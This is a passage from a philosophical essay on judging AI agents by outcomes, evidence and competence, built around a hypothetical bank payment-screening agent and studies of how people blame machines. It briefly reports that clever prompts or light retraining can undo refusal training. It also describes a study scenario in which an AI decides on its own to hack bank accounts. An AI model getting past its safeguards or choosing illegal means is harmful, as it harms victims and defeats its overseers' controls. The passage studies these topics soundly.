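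The evidence-relative answer can also be hard to apply. Some utilitarians adopted expected value because critics had objected that the objective theory is impractical, since nobody can know which action will have the best results. Feldman argues that adopting expected value does not answer this objection. Jill's case is easy because we supplied the options, probabilities and values, but a doctor on a ward has to find these herself and may know a treatment's expected value no better than its actual value.

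The norm also has to specify what counts as an AI agent's evidence. This might be what the agent has retrieved, what it could easily have retrieved, or whatever produced the confidence it reports. Suppose the agent skips a quick lookup that would have shown that a payee does not exist, reports that it is 99% sure the payment is legitimate, and releases it. Releasing the payment was the right choice given the agent's reported confidence. The bank presumably would still count this as a failure, so its norm has to cover the skipped lookup as well as the final decision.

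The objective "ought" still has uses. An auditor who knows how a payment turned out can use it to find the decisions that went badly, and an adviser can use it as the pharmacist did. But an agent must be able to act on an instruction with the information it has or can get. Even an objectivist therefore needs some version of the evidence-relative "ought" for giving instructions, though they may prefer to call it a decision procedure.

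### Why apt actions can be wrong

Sosa calls an action apt when it gets the right result through competence. Aptness does not replace both kinds of "ought", because Sosa's standards take the aim as given, which is why he could call a murderer's shot excellent. Hirvelä and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *The Cake Theory of Credit*, quote his claim that such a shot can be to the killer's credit as a shot and still be "an abominable crime, to the agent's moral discredit". They think that, on a theory like Sosa's, different kinds of performance plausibly receive different kinds of praise and blame.

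They also point to a parallel in ethics. Many philosophers hold that a right action has moral worth only if the agent deserves enough credit for doing the right thing. This view presupposes that we know which action was right before we ask who deserves credit for it, so a theory of credit cannot replace a theory of rightness.

*Engaged Epistemic Agents* (Broncano and Vega, 2011) uses a physician called Dr. House to separate skill from motive. In one version, he has an excellent record of healing patients but has never cared about their well-being. In another, he cares about them but is clumsy and succeeds by luck. Broncano and Vega argue that caring does not make someone a better diagnostician, because motives are not part of what makes a performance an achievement in that domain. By the same reasoning, a brilliant diagnosis cannot justify treating a patient who has refused treatment.

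An action with a decent aim can be right, either objectively or on the agent's evidence, without being apt. Suppose Jill gives John drug A and he dies of an allergy that nobody could have foreseen. She did what she ought to have done on her evidence, but her action was not apt because it failed. Suppose instead that she picks B at random and it cures him. She did what she objectively ought to have done, but the cure was not apt because she could not tell B from C. The murderer's shot, by contrast, is apt but not right in any sense that a moral theory would accept.

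### Judging afterwards and deciding now

An agent needs to know what to do before it acts, but nobody can establish that an action is apt until it has succeeded. The philosopher Matthew Chrisman makes a related objection to Sosa's account of belief, which treats a belief as a kind of attempt at truth and assesses it like an archer's shot.

Chrisman objects that believing something is a state, not something one does to reach an end. Sosa uses "performance" for any state, action or process with a constitutive aim, but Chrisman doubts that such a broad usage helps. The ink in a completed crossword is correct if it matches the solution, but only the act of filling in the crossword can be skilful.

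Chrisman agrees that forming a belief is a performance, but he thinks how a belief was formed often matters little to whether someone should hold it now. For example, he believes that his parents were born in Eastern Kentucky but has no idea when or how he came to believe it. He has learned a great deal since then, and what he ought to believe now depends on all of it. Norms of belief therefore have to cover how people maintain and revise the beliefs they already have, and Chrisman thinks Sosa's scheme covers this poorly. Maintaining a set of beliefs is more like maintaining a marriage, which people can do well or badly even though it has no end point at which it succeeds.

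Blocking a payment is something one does for an end, so the first part of the objection does not apply to it. The second part does apply to an AI agent that keeps notes. Suppose in March the agent properly checks a supplier's new account, finds that it is genuine and records this in a note. In June, other customers of the supplier report that thieves have diverted their payments. The note was apt when the agent wrote it, but whether the agent ought to rely on it in June depends on these reports.

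This limits what performance norms can do, but it isn't a reason to give them up. Broncano and Vega argue that guiding people's conduct is only part of what norms of knowledge are for, and that one also has to explain where the standards come from. The bank can use a performance norm to grade the March check and to decide whether the agent should keep making such checks, but it needs something else to determine what the agent should do with the payment in June.

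### Trying to succeed through competence

Sosa connects evaluation with guidance by holding that people can aim at aptness. On his view, someone who makes a judgment aims to get the answer right aptly, not merely to get it right. A quiz contestant who guesses also wants the right answer, but she does not count as judging, because she would be content to get it by luck.

Joshua Schechter has doubted that judgment aims at aptness. One reason for doubt is that people usually want the truth for the sake of something else. For example, a hotel guest looking for the fire exit has reason to use a reliable method, such as reading the plan on the door, because it is likely to lead her to the exit. If she found the exit by luck, it would be odd to say that she had failed at what she was trying to do. Sosa can reply that she was trying both to find the exit and to judge where it was, and that she succeeded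 only in finding it. This reply is coherent, but it depends on whether she was ever trying to judge where the exit was.

Even if people can aim at aptness, "succeed through competence" may not require an agent to do anything different from "succeed". The archer who must shoot follows both instructions by aiming as well as she can. She can do nothing more to make a hit come from her skill rather than from a second gust of wind.

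The instructions can lead to different actions when the agent is free not to act. Suppose the payment agent's checks are no more accurate than chance for invoices in a certain language. If the bank told it to get as many payments right as possible, and a held payment did not count as right, it would guess. If the bank told it to succeed through competence, it would hold these invoices for a clerk.

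Whether the agent *should* hold the payments depends on the stakes. Suppose a correct decision gains 1 point, an error loses 10, and holding a payment scores 0. The agent should then act only if its chance of being right is above 10/11, or about 91%. If an error loses only 1 point, it should act whenever that chance is above 50%. Sometimes even pure guessing is right. Someone locked in a burning room with ten unfamiliar keys should start trying them rather than wait for a way to pick the right one by skill.

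The evidence-relative "ought" already accounts for these differences. Under it, the agent should hold a payment when guessing is too dangerous, and guess when waiting would be worse. "Succeed through competence" is therefore better understood as a rule of thumb for situations where errors are serious and someone more competent is available. A developer can also use it as a design requirement, for example by removing grey borders from the training scans so that the agent cannot learn to rely on them.

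### How people judge machines

How ordinary people judge machines is a different question, which psychologists can study by experiment. For *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) ran dozens of experiments with a total of 5,904 people in the United States. Participants read short descriptions of an action. The researchers randomly assigned them to a version in which either a person or a machine performed the action, and otherwise kept the descriptions the same. About 150 to 200 people judged each version.

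One of their scenarios is similar to Jackson's case. A tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000 people, and a politician or an algorithm must choose between trying to evacuate everyone, with a 50% chance of success, and saving half the town for certain. On average, 5,000 people survive either way. In one version, the decision-maker tries to evacuate everyone and fails. In another, the attempt succeeds, and in a third, the decision-maker chooses the safe option.

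When the gamble failed, participants judged the politician much more favourably than the algorithm. They considered the politician's decision more moral and less harmful, and were more likely to say they would have made it themselves. They also rated the politician more favourably when the gamble succeeded. When the decision-maker chose the safe option, participants rated the two similarly for harm and morality.

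Neither the objective nor the evidence-relative "ought" can explain why participants favoured the politician, because in each version the politician and the algorithm had the same information and got the same result. Hidalgo and colleagues suggest that people see the politician as a moral agent who tried to save everyone, and the algorithm as a defective system that failed because of its limited capacities. If so, participants were treating one bad result as evidence that the machine was incompetent. But a gamble with a 50% chance of success fails half the time however competent the gambler is, so a single failure is poor evidence of incompetence.

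To summarise the experiments, the researchers fitted a statistical model to more than 27,000 responses. It predicts how wrong a participant considered an action (W) from how harmful (H) and how intentional (I) the same participant considered it:

W = B₁H + B₂I + B₃HI + η + ε

All three ratings run from 0 to 1, and 0.5 on the wrongness scale means neither right nor wrong. The HI term lets the effect of harm depend on intention, η accounts for participants who are generally harsh or lenient, and ε is the variation the model doesn't explain. The researchers estimated the model separately for human and machine actions.

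The estimates for machines and humans differ mainly in two coefficients. In one version of the model, the coefficient for harm alone is 0.345 for machines and 0.182 for humans, so when people see no intention, harm adds almost twice as much to the predicted wrongness of a machine's action as to that of a human's. The coefficient for harm combined with intention is 0.303 for machines and 0.513 for humans. The coefficient for intention alone is about −0.16 for both. If an action is as harmful as possible, going from no intention to full intention therefore raises its predicted wrongness by about 0.35 for a human but only 0.14 for a machine.

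Hidalgo and colleagues summarise the pattern by saying that people judge "humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo writes that people judge machines as consequentialists would, ignoring intent, and judge humans in a way closer to Kant's ethics. The researchers acknowledge in the book that the slogan is a simplification, and the estimates show that it simplifies considerably. Harm alone explains more than 40% of the variation in judged wrongness for both humans and machines, while intention alone explains at most 2% for either. Adding intention and its combination with harm brings the total to 48% for humans and 43% for machines. People seem to judge both largely by perceived harm, and to give intention extra weight when a human causes the harm.

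The model also cannot show that perceived harm and intention *cause* people to consider an action wrong. The same participants gave all three ratings, and each rating may depend on whether they were reading about a human or a machine. Participants might have rated an action as more intentional because they already disapproved of it. Hidalgo and colleagues call the assumption behind their model "heroic", meaning that even people who use it think it is untrue.

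In scenarios about hiring, university admissions and promotion, participants judged humans more harshly than machines for making a biased decision and gave them more credit for correcting one. In accidents that caused physical harm, participants judged machines more harshly. When a car swerved to avoid a falling tree and injured a pedestrian, they even attributed more intention to a driverless car than to a human driver.

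The model in these experiments has no measure of competence, which matters for performance norms. Intention is not a substitute, since a clumsy doctor can have the best intentions. Testing whether people apply a performance norm to machines would require varying how skilfully a machine acted while keeping its result the same. For example, participants could compare the payment agent's block of the diverted payment with its block based on a grey border. The finding that people give more weight to a human's intentions does not show how they would judge those two blocks.

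### When a machine seems more like an agent

If people judge machines differently because they attribute a different kind of mind to them, changing that attribution should change the judgment. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) tested this with 719 people from the UK, of whom 625 gave valid responses. Participants read about Alice, who was described either as a human or as one of four machines, which were high or low in agency (planning and acting) and high or low in experience (the ability to feel). They then rated Alice's actions in nine scenarios, most of which came from the earlier book.

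Perceived agency made a difference, but the researchers found no robust effect of experience. In their simplified model of the results, harm has a coefficient of 0.38 for a low-agency machine. For a high-agency machine, the coefficient starts at 0.215 and rises with perceived intention, as it does for humans. The average gap between the wrongness predicted for a machine and for a human, across all levels of harm and intention, was 0.0675 for low-agency machines and 0.0298 for high-agency ones.

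The estimates support the claim about harm better than they support the claim about intention. Zhang and colleagues report that when harm is at its median level of 0.4, the effect of intention rises from 0.222 for a low-agency machine to 0.346 for a high-agency one. To get this result, they dropped every term that was not statistically significant in both versions of their model. One dropped term reduces the effect of intention when agency is high. If we keep all the terms in the version that adjusts for differences between participants, and set experience to zero, then at the same level of harm the effect falls from about 0.41 to about 0.26. In both versions, however, harm matters less for a high-agency machine when people see little intention. The safer conclusion is that people are more forgiving of accidents when a machine seems able to plan and act.

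### Blame for the user, the developer and the machine

When an AI agent causes harm, people have usually built, instructed or deployed it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies of how participants from the UK and the US divide responsibility in such cases. In the basic scenario, a user tells an AI system to make money, and the system decides to do this by hacking bank accounts.

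The researchers also varied who chose the illegal method, and in one study they swapped the roles so that the AI gave the instruction and the human hacked the accounts. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. The averages below are rounded to whole numbers.

| Who hacked the accounts | Who chose hacking as the method | Blame for the AI | Blame for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Human | 47 | 87 |
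| AI | AI | 74 | 50 |
| Human | AI | 57 | 87 |
| Human | Human | 26 | 94 |

In the first two rows, the AI hacks the accounts and the victims lose money, but participants blamed the AI much more when it had chosen the method itself, so they were not judging it by the outcome alone. This is consistent with the experiments of Hidalgo and colleagues, whose model also gives intention some weight for machines, but it shows that the slogan explains little once an AI agent chooses its own means. Participants still judged the AI differently from a person, giving 74 points of blame to an AI that decided to hack accounts and 94 to a human who made the same decision. The difference was larger when the hacker was only following instructions, with 47 points for the AI and 87 for the human.

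Carro and Lagnado attribute the difference to perceived autonomy. A person told to commit a crime can refuse, so complying suggests that the person shares the criminal purpose. An AI system may seem to have had less choice. The explanation is plausible, but the studies did not measure how much freedom participants thought the AI had.

The remaining studies added other parties. When the scenario mentioned the company that had developed the AI, participants held the company highly responsible for causing the harm. Their ratings of the user fell, while their ratings of the AI barely changed. Participants judged a developer who had skipped the safety tests about as causally responsible as one who had run the tests and ignored the results. In another study, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. This made it look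 as though more parties were involved. When the AI had chosen the method, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing.

Courts face a version of this problem, because an AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 people in the US as mock jurors and gave each two cases of accidental harm involving generative AI. In the first phase, the jurors could divide fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the AI itself. As many as 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide fault again.

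The jurors often moved the AI's share of the fault to the victim or the user rather than to the company that deployed the AI. This happened in 27% to 73% of the cases in which a juror had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation. Suppose a victim has lost $100,000 and was initially assigned no fault, and a juror then moves 10 percentage points of fault from the AI to the victim. Under a rule that reduces compensation in proportion to fault, the victim's compensation falls by $10,000. The victim receives nothing under contributory negligence, which bars compensation for any victim who is even partly at fault.

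In the last phase, the jurors learned how their percentages would affect the payments, but this seldom changed how they divided fault. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a narrow exception to protect victims, under which anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care could be liable for all the damages owed to the victim, not only their own share.

### From what people judge to what they ought to judge

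Hidalgo and colleagues, like Carro and Lagnado, present their work as descriptive. The fact that people judge machines by their outcomes doesn't show that machines ought to meet an outcome norm, because people's judgments can be biased. Hidalgo and colleagues warn that if people react more strongly to a machine's errors, hospitals might reject a diagnostic tool that makes fewer errors than doctors do.

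Philosophers rely on judgments about cases too. The argument from Jackson's drug case starts from the intuition that Jill ought to give drug A, and it is not obvious why that intuition should count for more than the judgments of thousands of participants. One difference is that anyone can examine the reason for the intuition, which is that B and C each have an even chance of killing John. The experiments recorded how people rated an action, but did not establish whether they had a good reason for the rating. Some ratings also changed when nothing relevant did. For example, describing the AI as two components made participants blame the user less.

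Someone who defends different norms for humans and machines could still start from the findings, but would need to identify a difference between the two that justifies different norms. For example, a company can retest and correct a machine that keeps producing bad results without settling whether the machine intended them, and this may be a reason to give results more weight when judging machines. That argument supports keeping a close record of the payment agent's errors, but not condemning the tsunami algorithm more than the politician for losing the same gamble.

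## Whether an AI system has a competence of its own

A record of the payment agent's errors shows how often it failed, but not whether it is competent. Attributing a competence to anything requires specifying an aim, a success rate and a range of conditions. "The agent is competent at screening payments" is incomplete in the same way as "the car does 50 miles to the gallon", which tells a buyer little unless she knows what kind of roads the figure applies to.

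The success rate used to judge an agent's competence has to suit the agent's aim. If one payment in 200 is fraudulent, an agent that releases every payment decides 99.5% of them correctly but stops no fraud. The bank therefore needs separate success rates for fraudulent and honest payments. How high a rate has to be also varies. A baseball player who gets a hit in three attempts out of ten is very good, but few banks would call an agent competent if it stopped three frauds in ten. Ólafsson (2025) reports in *Trust, Testimony, and Transmission* that, on Sosa's view, the norms of each domain determine what counts as reliable enough.

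### Seat, shape and situation

Sosa divides a competence into three parts. The seat is the skill itself, which an archer keeps while she is asleep. Her shape is the condition she is in, such as being awake and sober, and her situation includes the light and the wind. She has a complete competence only when she has the skill, is in good shape and is in a good situation. What counts as good shape depends on the archer. Ólafsson points out that if she shoots just as well drunk, being drunk does not put her in bad shape.

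Ólafsson applies this scheme to language models. A competence is a disposition, so a machine can have one whether or not it is conscious.

| Part | Archer | Payment agent | How the agent could lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | skill at shooting | weights, the numbers that training adjusted | retraining on bad examples |
| Shape | awake and sober | prompt, memory and computing budget for this run | a budget too small to finish the check |
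| Situation | good light, little wind | tools, account file and incoming orders | a corrupted account file |

Ólafsson instead counts reliable training data as part of a language model's situation. Data that the agent reads while it works do seem to belong there. But training data have already shaped the weights by then, so an agent that learned from bad examples is more like an archer with a bad teacher than like one shooting in the dark.

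An agent can be competent one day and incompetent the next without any change in its weights. Suppose that on Monday the payment agent has time to read each order and look up the account number. On Tuesday the bank cuts the agent's computing budget, and it has to decide before it can look up the number. On Wednesday the bank restores the budget, but an update has scrambled the account file. The agent has the same skill on all three days but a complete competence only on Monday.

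Real models vary in this way. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf 2024) describes an experimental model that refines its internal state in repeated steps before answering. It had to complete a sentence about someone who tried to make lamps by putting glow sticks in jars, but had to get larger jars because something was too big. After a few steps the model favoured the wrong answer, "jars", but with more steps and the same weights it favoured "glow sticks". Tools can make a similar difference. Language models do badly on some letter puzzles that use a scrambled alphabet, and one proposed explanation is that these puzzles require counting positions, which the models do poorly unless they can run a short program.

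*Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt 2021) describes a drone that normally identifies targets by combining its own vision system with a human operator's judgment and intelligence reports. If its communications fail, it has only its vision system left, and Devitt thinks it may have to withdraw from the mission. The vision system works as well as before, but the drone as a whole can no longer identify targets well enough.

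### Whether it would succeed if it tried

Competence involves trying, and it is not obvious what trying could be for a language model. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, offer an answer that does not require a will or an intention. They use "trying" to do something as shorthand for cases where the best explanation of a model's output is that it was directed at doing that thing. On their analysis, a model is able to do something if and only if there are background conditions in which it reliably succeeds when it tries, across a range of relevant inputs.

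The clause is meant to exclude coincidences. In one of their examples, Kevin separates Ming vases from forgeries with great accuracy, but he is sorting them by condition, and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. He reliably gets the right result without being able to detect forgeries. Similarly, a model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will give the right answer to 23 + 34.

Harding and Sharadin propose changing a model's input to find out whether it is trying to do the task. The output should change only if the change to the input matters to the task. A model that is adding 23 + 34 will change its answer if 23 becomes 24, but not if "plus" replaces the plus sign. A change that matters must also alter the correct answer, so changing the sum to 24 + 33 would not work, because the answer is still 57. The payment agent fails this test when it blocks a forged order because of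 the grey border. If the bank crops the border, the agent releases the order, even though the signature is still forged. An evaluator discards outputs that fail the test and measures how reliably the model succeeds on the rest.

An AI system that doesn't do something may be unable to do it or may not be trying. Developers often train a model on human preferences so that it refuses harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training usually leaves the model's ability intact and only makes it less likely to try. As evidence, they note that a clever prompt can get around the refusals and a little further training can undo them. A model's refusal to write a fraudulent email is therefore poor evidence that it cannot write one.

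But suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt could get the model to try. The model then seems to have lost the ability, even if it would still succeed if it tried. Similarly, someone with a severe phobia could pick up a spider if she tried, but she cannot bring herself to try. Harding and Sharadin mention an amendment that requires the model to have available some action by which it would succeed. They suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model produces text that counts as the action. This handles the perfectly trained model, but it makes ability a matter of degree. The amendment therefore needs a threshold, because even a program that picks words at random has a tiny chance of producing any given text.

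The input test can also classify a weak attempt as no attempt. Suppose the payent agent examines signatures but cannot detect the best forgeries. Replacing one of those forgeries with a genuine signature would not change its verdict, so under the test, the agent counts as not trying to detect forgery, and the evaluator discards a failure that should count. The forgeries that remain are mostly easy ones, so the agent looks more reliable than it is. Harding and Sharadin do warn against attributing an ability to a model that tries on only a narrow range of inputs. It would be safer to establish from a whole batch of orders that the agent is examining signatures, and then count every order in the batch.

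They acknowledge other limits. If two abilities would produce the same outputs in all conditions, no behavioural test can tell them apart. In translation, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. They think researchers may have to look inside the model in such cases.

One also has to decide what "the model" includes. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its trained function and treat the prompt, the filters and the procedure for choosing words as background conditions. This boundary is narrow for an agent. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps its records. They note that adding the harness may produce a capacity that the bare model lacks.

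Harding and Sharadin's rule for such cases is to treat something as part of the model to the extent that evaluators hold it fixed in every evaluation. By this rule, the code that looks up account numbers is part of the payment agent if the bank never runs the agent without it. The account file changes every day, so it belongs to the agent's situation.

### The generality problem

Suppose the payment agent decides 95% of one bank's payments correctly, but only 60% of payments across all banks. If competence requires 90%, the agent is competent at screening this bank's payments but not at screening payments in general. Every payment it screens at this bank fits both descriptions, and the definition of competence doesn't determine which figure to use. Philosophers call this the generality problem. It first arose for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced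 it, because any process can be described more broadly or more narrowly, and its reliability changes with the description.

Narrower classes of payment give further figures. Suppose that five in six of the bank's payments are large, and the agent decides 99% of these correctly, while the rest are small invoices, of which it decides 75% correctly. The average is still 95%. The agent's reliability on a small invoice is then 75%, 95% or 60%, depending on whether one counts small invoices at this bank, all payments at this bank or payments everywhere. In the narrowest class, which contains only this invoice, its success rate is either 100% or 0%. For that class, a performance norm is the same as an outcome norm, because the agent counts as reliable only if its decision is right.

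Applications of reliabilism to AI assess reliability over a range of situations but give no general way to choose that range. According to *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), the probability of forming a true belief from a model's output equals the model's accuracy "over the relevant set of situations". *Beyond transparency* (2025) treats reliability as a propensity to produce true outputs, not merely a track record, and follows the philosopher William Alston in requiring favourable results over "an appropriate range of cases". A propensity is a better candidate for competence than a record, which may be short or lucky, but assessing it still requires choosing the range of cases.

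The difference can be large for language models. Van Duijn and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, decoded messages written in a simple code. It succeeded 51% of the time when the message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. Newer models that reason before answering do much better, but their accuracy still depends on how probable the text of the answer is.

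One way to choose between the two figures is by how the model will be used. Harding and Sharadin distinguish a general ability from an ability specific to a deployment, which an evaluator measures on the inputs and in the conditions that the model will meet there. The 95% and the 60% then describe two different abilities, and the bank should care about the first. They accept that Kevin could have this restricted kind of ability even if he had merely memorised the vases, provided his employer never showed him a new one. However, a seller can describe the use so narrowly that almost any system counts as competent. The use can also change without notice, for example when the bank takes over a competitor.

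*Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning (2019)* proposes dividing the possible inputs into regions, because good average accuracy is weak evidence about any particular prediction. Its "epistemic classifiers" try to identify the regions where the training data support a prediction, and they abstain elsewhere. A payment agent built this way would decide the large payments and pass many of the small invoices to a clerk. The choice of range for judging its competence is then less pressing, because the agent makes predictions only where it has support. But developers still have to choose what counts as support, and how strict they are affects how reliable the remaining predictions are.

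Another option is to choose the range by how the agent works. Millière and Rathkopf connect competence to how general and flexible a system's computations are. A system that has learned a general method of addition is competent at it, but one that relies on a giant table of memorised sums is not, because it cannot handle a sum missing from the table. By extension, the natural range for the payment agent's competence would be the cases where its method of comparing account numbers works.

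This can change how we read the 60%. Perhaps the other banks keep no usable file of account numbers, so the agent has the same skill there but lacks the file it needs. At banks with good files, it might also succeed 95% of the time. Or perhaps it has memorised the habits of this bank's customers, and its skill is limited to this bank. Both explanations fit the same two percentages, but the bank could tell them apart by running the agent at another bank that has a good file. The agent's success rate on the bank's own payments matters most for deciding whether to use it today, but judging how far its competence extends also requires knowing its method.

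### Why a test can mislead in both directions

Psychologists distinguish competence, which is a capacity, from performance, which is the score that reflects it. This distinction affects what we can infer from any of these percentages. Firestone, in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), argues that researchers had neglected it when comparing people with machines. A machine may fail because it lacks a capacity or because something superficial prevents it from showing the capacity. Firestone calls for "species-fair" comparisons, which equalise such constraints as far as possible.

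Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard of success on a task under ideal conditions. This roughly corresponds to what Sosa calls the seat. They think researchers readily recognise that a language model can pass a test without competence, but often overlook that a competent model can fail one.

Sometimes a test requires an ability beyond the one it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank, for example, tested whether language models were sensitive to grammar. When they showed a model "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" and asked which was better, the model also had to make an explicit judgment about the two sentences and report it as a number. The models often did better when the researchers instead compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences.

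People and models can also receive unequal instructions. Earlier research found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences, but the people had received training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more complicated than any the people had seen.

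A model's own computations can also interfere with its performance. Researchers trained small networks to do modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, and found that a network could develop a general method while answers it had memorised earlier still interfered with its results. Its test score improved after further training removed the memorised answers.

Almost any failure can be blamed on something other than the competence, so a claim of competence risks becoming immune to evidence. Millière and Rathkopf suggest checking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes. If the payment agent misses a fraud because it cannot read a blurred scan, its method of comparing account numbers is intact. But its task is to screen payments, which it cannot do without reading them. The blurred scan therefore excuses the agent in a test of number comparison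 but not in a test of payment screening, at least if the bank regularly receives blurred scans.

A bank deciding whether to rely on the agent may not care why it fails, because a failure can let thieves through even if the agent has a hidden competence. The engineers need to know the cause to decide whether to retrain the agent, give it more time or buy a better scanner.

A model can also pass a test by using memory or shortcuts. Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that GPT-4 had memorised much of a standard collection of causes and effects, which made the collection a poor test of the model's causal reasoning. They also describe research on BERT, an earlier language model that scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. BERT relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its score fell when researchers wrote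 examples in which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

Millière and Rathkopf add that a method can be unfamiliar without being a shortcut. They use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from a person. A payment agent might detect fraud from a pattern in the timing of a firm's invoices, something no clerk has ever checked. If the pattern does indicate fraud and the agent can use it with new firms, there is no reason to call the ability fake.

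### Virtues of a knife

Philosophers have used theories of competence and virtue for several purposes in AI research. The most ambitious is Miracchi's (2019) in *A competence framework for artificial intelligence research*, which is to guide researchers in building an artificial agent that has a mind in the same sense as humans and animals do. We can judge the payment agent without assuming that it has such a mind, just as we can judge a thermostat.

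In *Virtues for AI*, Ohlhorst defines a virtue as an excellent disposition and classifies the virtues that AI systems could have by domain, norm and mode. The domain can be moral, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), aesthetic or practical. The norm is what makes the disposition excellent, and it may refer to the agent's own capacities or to a value that the disposition serves, such as truth or the good of a community. The mode can be reliabilist, meaning that the virtue reliably produces good results, or responsibilist, meaning that it involves good motivation, as intellectual honesty does. On this scheme, the payment agent's skill at spotting a false account number would be a reliabilist epistemic virtue, with truth as the relevant value.

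The scheme is useful because it keeps people from mistaking one type of virtue for another. Ohlhorst regards the language models of the time as good at producing plausible text but unreliable at producing true statements. A user impressed by the writing may wrongly infer that the content is equally good. Ohlhorst compares the systems' virtues to "the instrumental virtues of a knife", rather than those of a knight, because they serve particular purposes and the systems cannot develop them on their own.

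Ohlhorst considers Sosa's account the best fit for systems of this type, partly because it allows for auxiliary competences, which help other competences to work. Curiosity, for example, does not itself produce true beliefs, but it may lead someone to climb a mountain, where she can see more. Ohlhorst's example for AI is a plugin that makes ChatGPT check its answers against Wikipedia before giving them. The plugin gives the system something like a good habit without requiring it to care about truth.

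Ohlhorst writes that machine learning models do not "reflect or reason in any way" and cannot plan, but this is hard to maintain about later models. According to Millière and Rathkopf, studies of models' internal workings show that the models use the intermediate steps they write before answering. Using these steps does not amount to good motivation, but it weakens the case for classing every AI system with tools such as knives without further tests.

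Ólafsson uses Sosa's theory to distinguish narrow AI from general AI. A narrow system has a complete competence in some domain, such as chess. A general one would also have the skill to reflect on whether its competence is in order. Ólafsson argues that language models lack this skill, because they produce falsehoods without detecting them and cannot assess whether their data are sound. If the engineers warn a model that something is wrong, the engineers are doing the reflecting, and Ólafsson doubts that the model could use the warning properly.

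The last point seems too strong. If the payment agent reads a notice that the account file is corrupted, and from then on holds every payment it would have blocked for a new number, it has used the warning about as well as a clerk would. A clerk would also have learned about the file from somebody else. How far models can detect such problems without help is an empirical question. Van Duijn and colleagues say that the behavioural evidence about language models' self-knowledge is growing, but that the evidence about agents is sparse.

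Devitt applies Sosa's theory to weapons, whose errors can be fatal. One design is a weapon that acts only when it knows, such as the Phalanx, a ship's gun that searches for, tracks and fires at incoming threats. It checks whether an object is approaching, whether it could manoeuvre to hit the ship and whether its speed is within certain limits. Devitt considers this safe because only weapons could meet the criteria. The designers make practical use of the generality problem by choosing a narrow range of conditions in which the success rate is high.

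For more varied missions, Devitt proposes a mixed design. A drone could navigate on the basis of probabilities, even where it lacks knowledge. Before using lethal force, it would have to meet Sosa's higher standard of reflective knowledge, which involves assessing how it came to its belief, with human input where appropriate. Similarly, a bank might let its AI agent sort payments freely but require a clerk's approval before the agent closes an account. Such a design depends on the system recognising which of its actions are high-risk, and someone has to test that competence too.

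### Whether the competence belongs to the makers

Devitt also describes an autonomous drone that drops retardant on a fire, and calls its performance apt when it succeeds through sophisticated programming and comprehensive testing. One could object that the competence belongs to the programmers and testers. Devitt says that the competences of engineers and operators play a role in whether the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that corrects its course using stored maps, hits its target.

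Testing a drone gives people evidence that it is competent and may lead them to improve it, but an untested drone could put out a fire just as skilfully. Programming partly explains why the drone has its ability at all. Still, the competence can belong to the drone even though it came from programmers, just as a surgeon's skill is her own even though she learned it from her teachers.

Sosa requires a competence to be based in the agent. Someone who credits the makers with a machine's success could reply that a surgeon has made her training her own, while a machine merely carries out what its makers decided. This is sometimes true. Suppose the bank's engineers learn that a thief is using an account and write code that blocks all payments to it. When the agent blocks a payment, its success depends on the engineers' discovery that the account was the thief's, and the agent itself adds little.

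A learned skill is different because the makers may not have it. Devitt notes that not even the developers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, could say how it evaluated a position and chose its next move. Their competence was in building programs that learn. That competence helps to explain why AlphaGo existed, but the developers could not have used it to find AlphaGo's good moves themselves. The same may be true of the payment agent if it detects frauds that its engineers would miss.

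The engineers and the agent can both have real competence, because their aims differ. The engineers aim to build an agent that screens payments well, while the agent aims to get each payment right. Either competence can exist without the other. Careful engineers may build an agent that screens badly. An agent built carelessly may also turn out to be good by accident, and it could then block a payment through its own competence although its makers showed none.

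Whether the competence is the agent's own is less clear when people contribute while it is working. If a hidden clerk makes every decision and the agent only passes it on, the competence is the clerk's. If the agent compares account numbers and a clerk keeps the file accurate, whose competence it is depends on where one draws the agent's boundary. If the file counts as outside the agent, the agent has the skill and the clerk provides a good situation for using it. But van Duijn and colleagues compare an agent's external records to a notebook in the extended view of the mind, which counts a notebook that someone reliably consults as part of her thinking. On this view, the payment agent's file would be part of the competence, which would belong to a larger system that includes the file and perhaps the clerk.

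The boundary of the agent should at least be the same in every case. If a supplier counts the clerk's file as part of the agent when the agent catches a thief, but not when an outdated entry in the file blocks an honest customer, it is using two definitions of the agent, and the success rate under either one will be lower than the rate in its brochure.

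## Whether a success came from competence or luck

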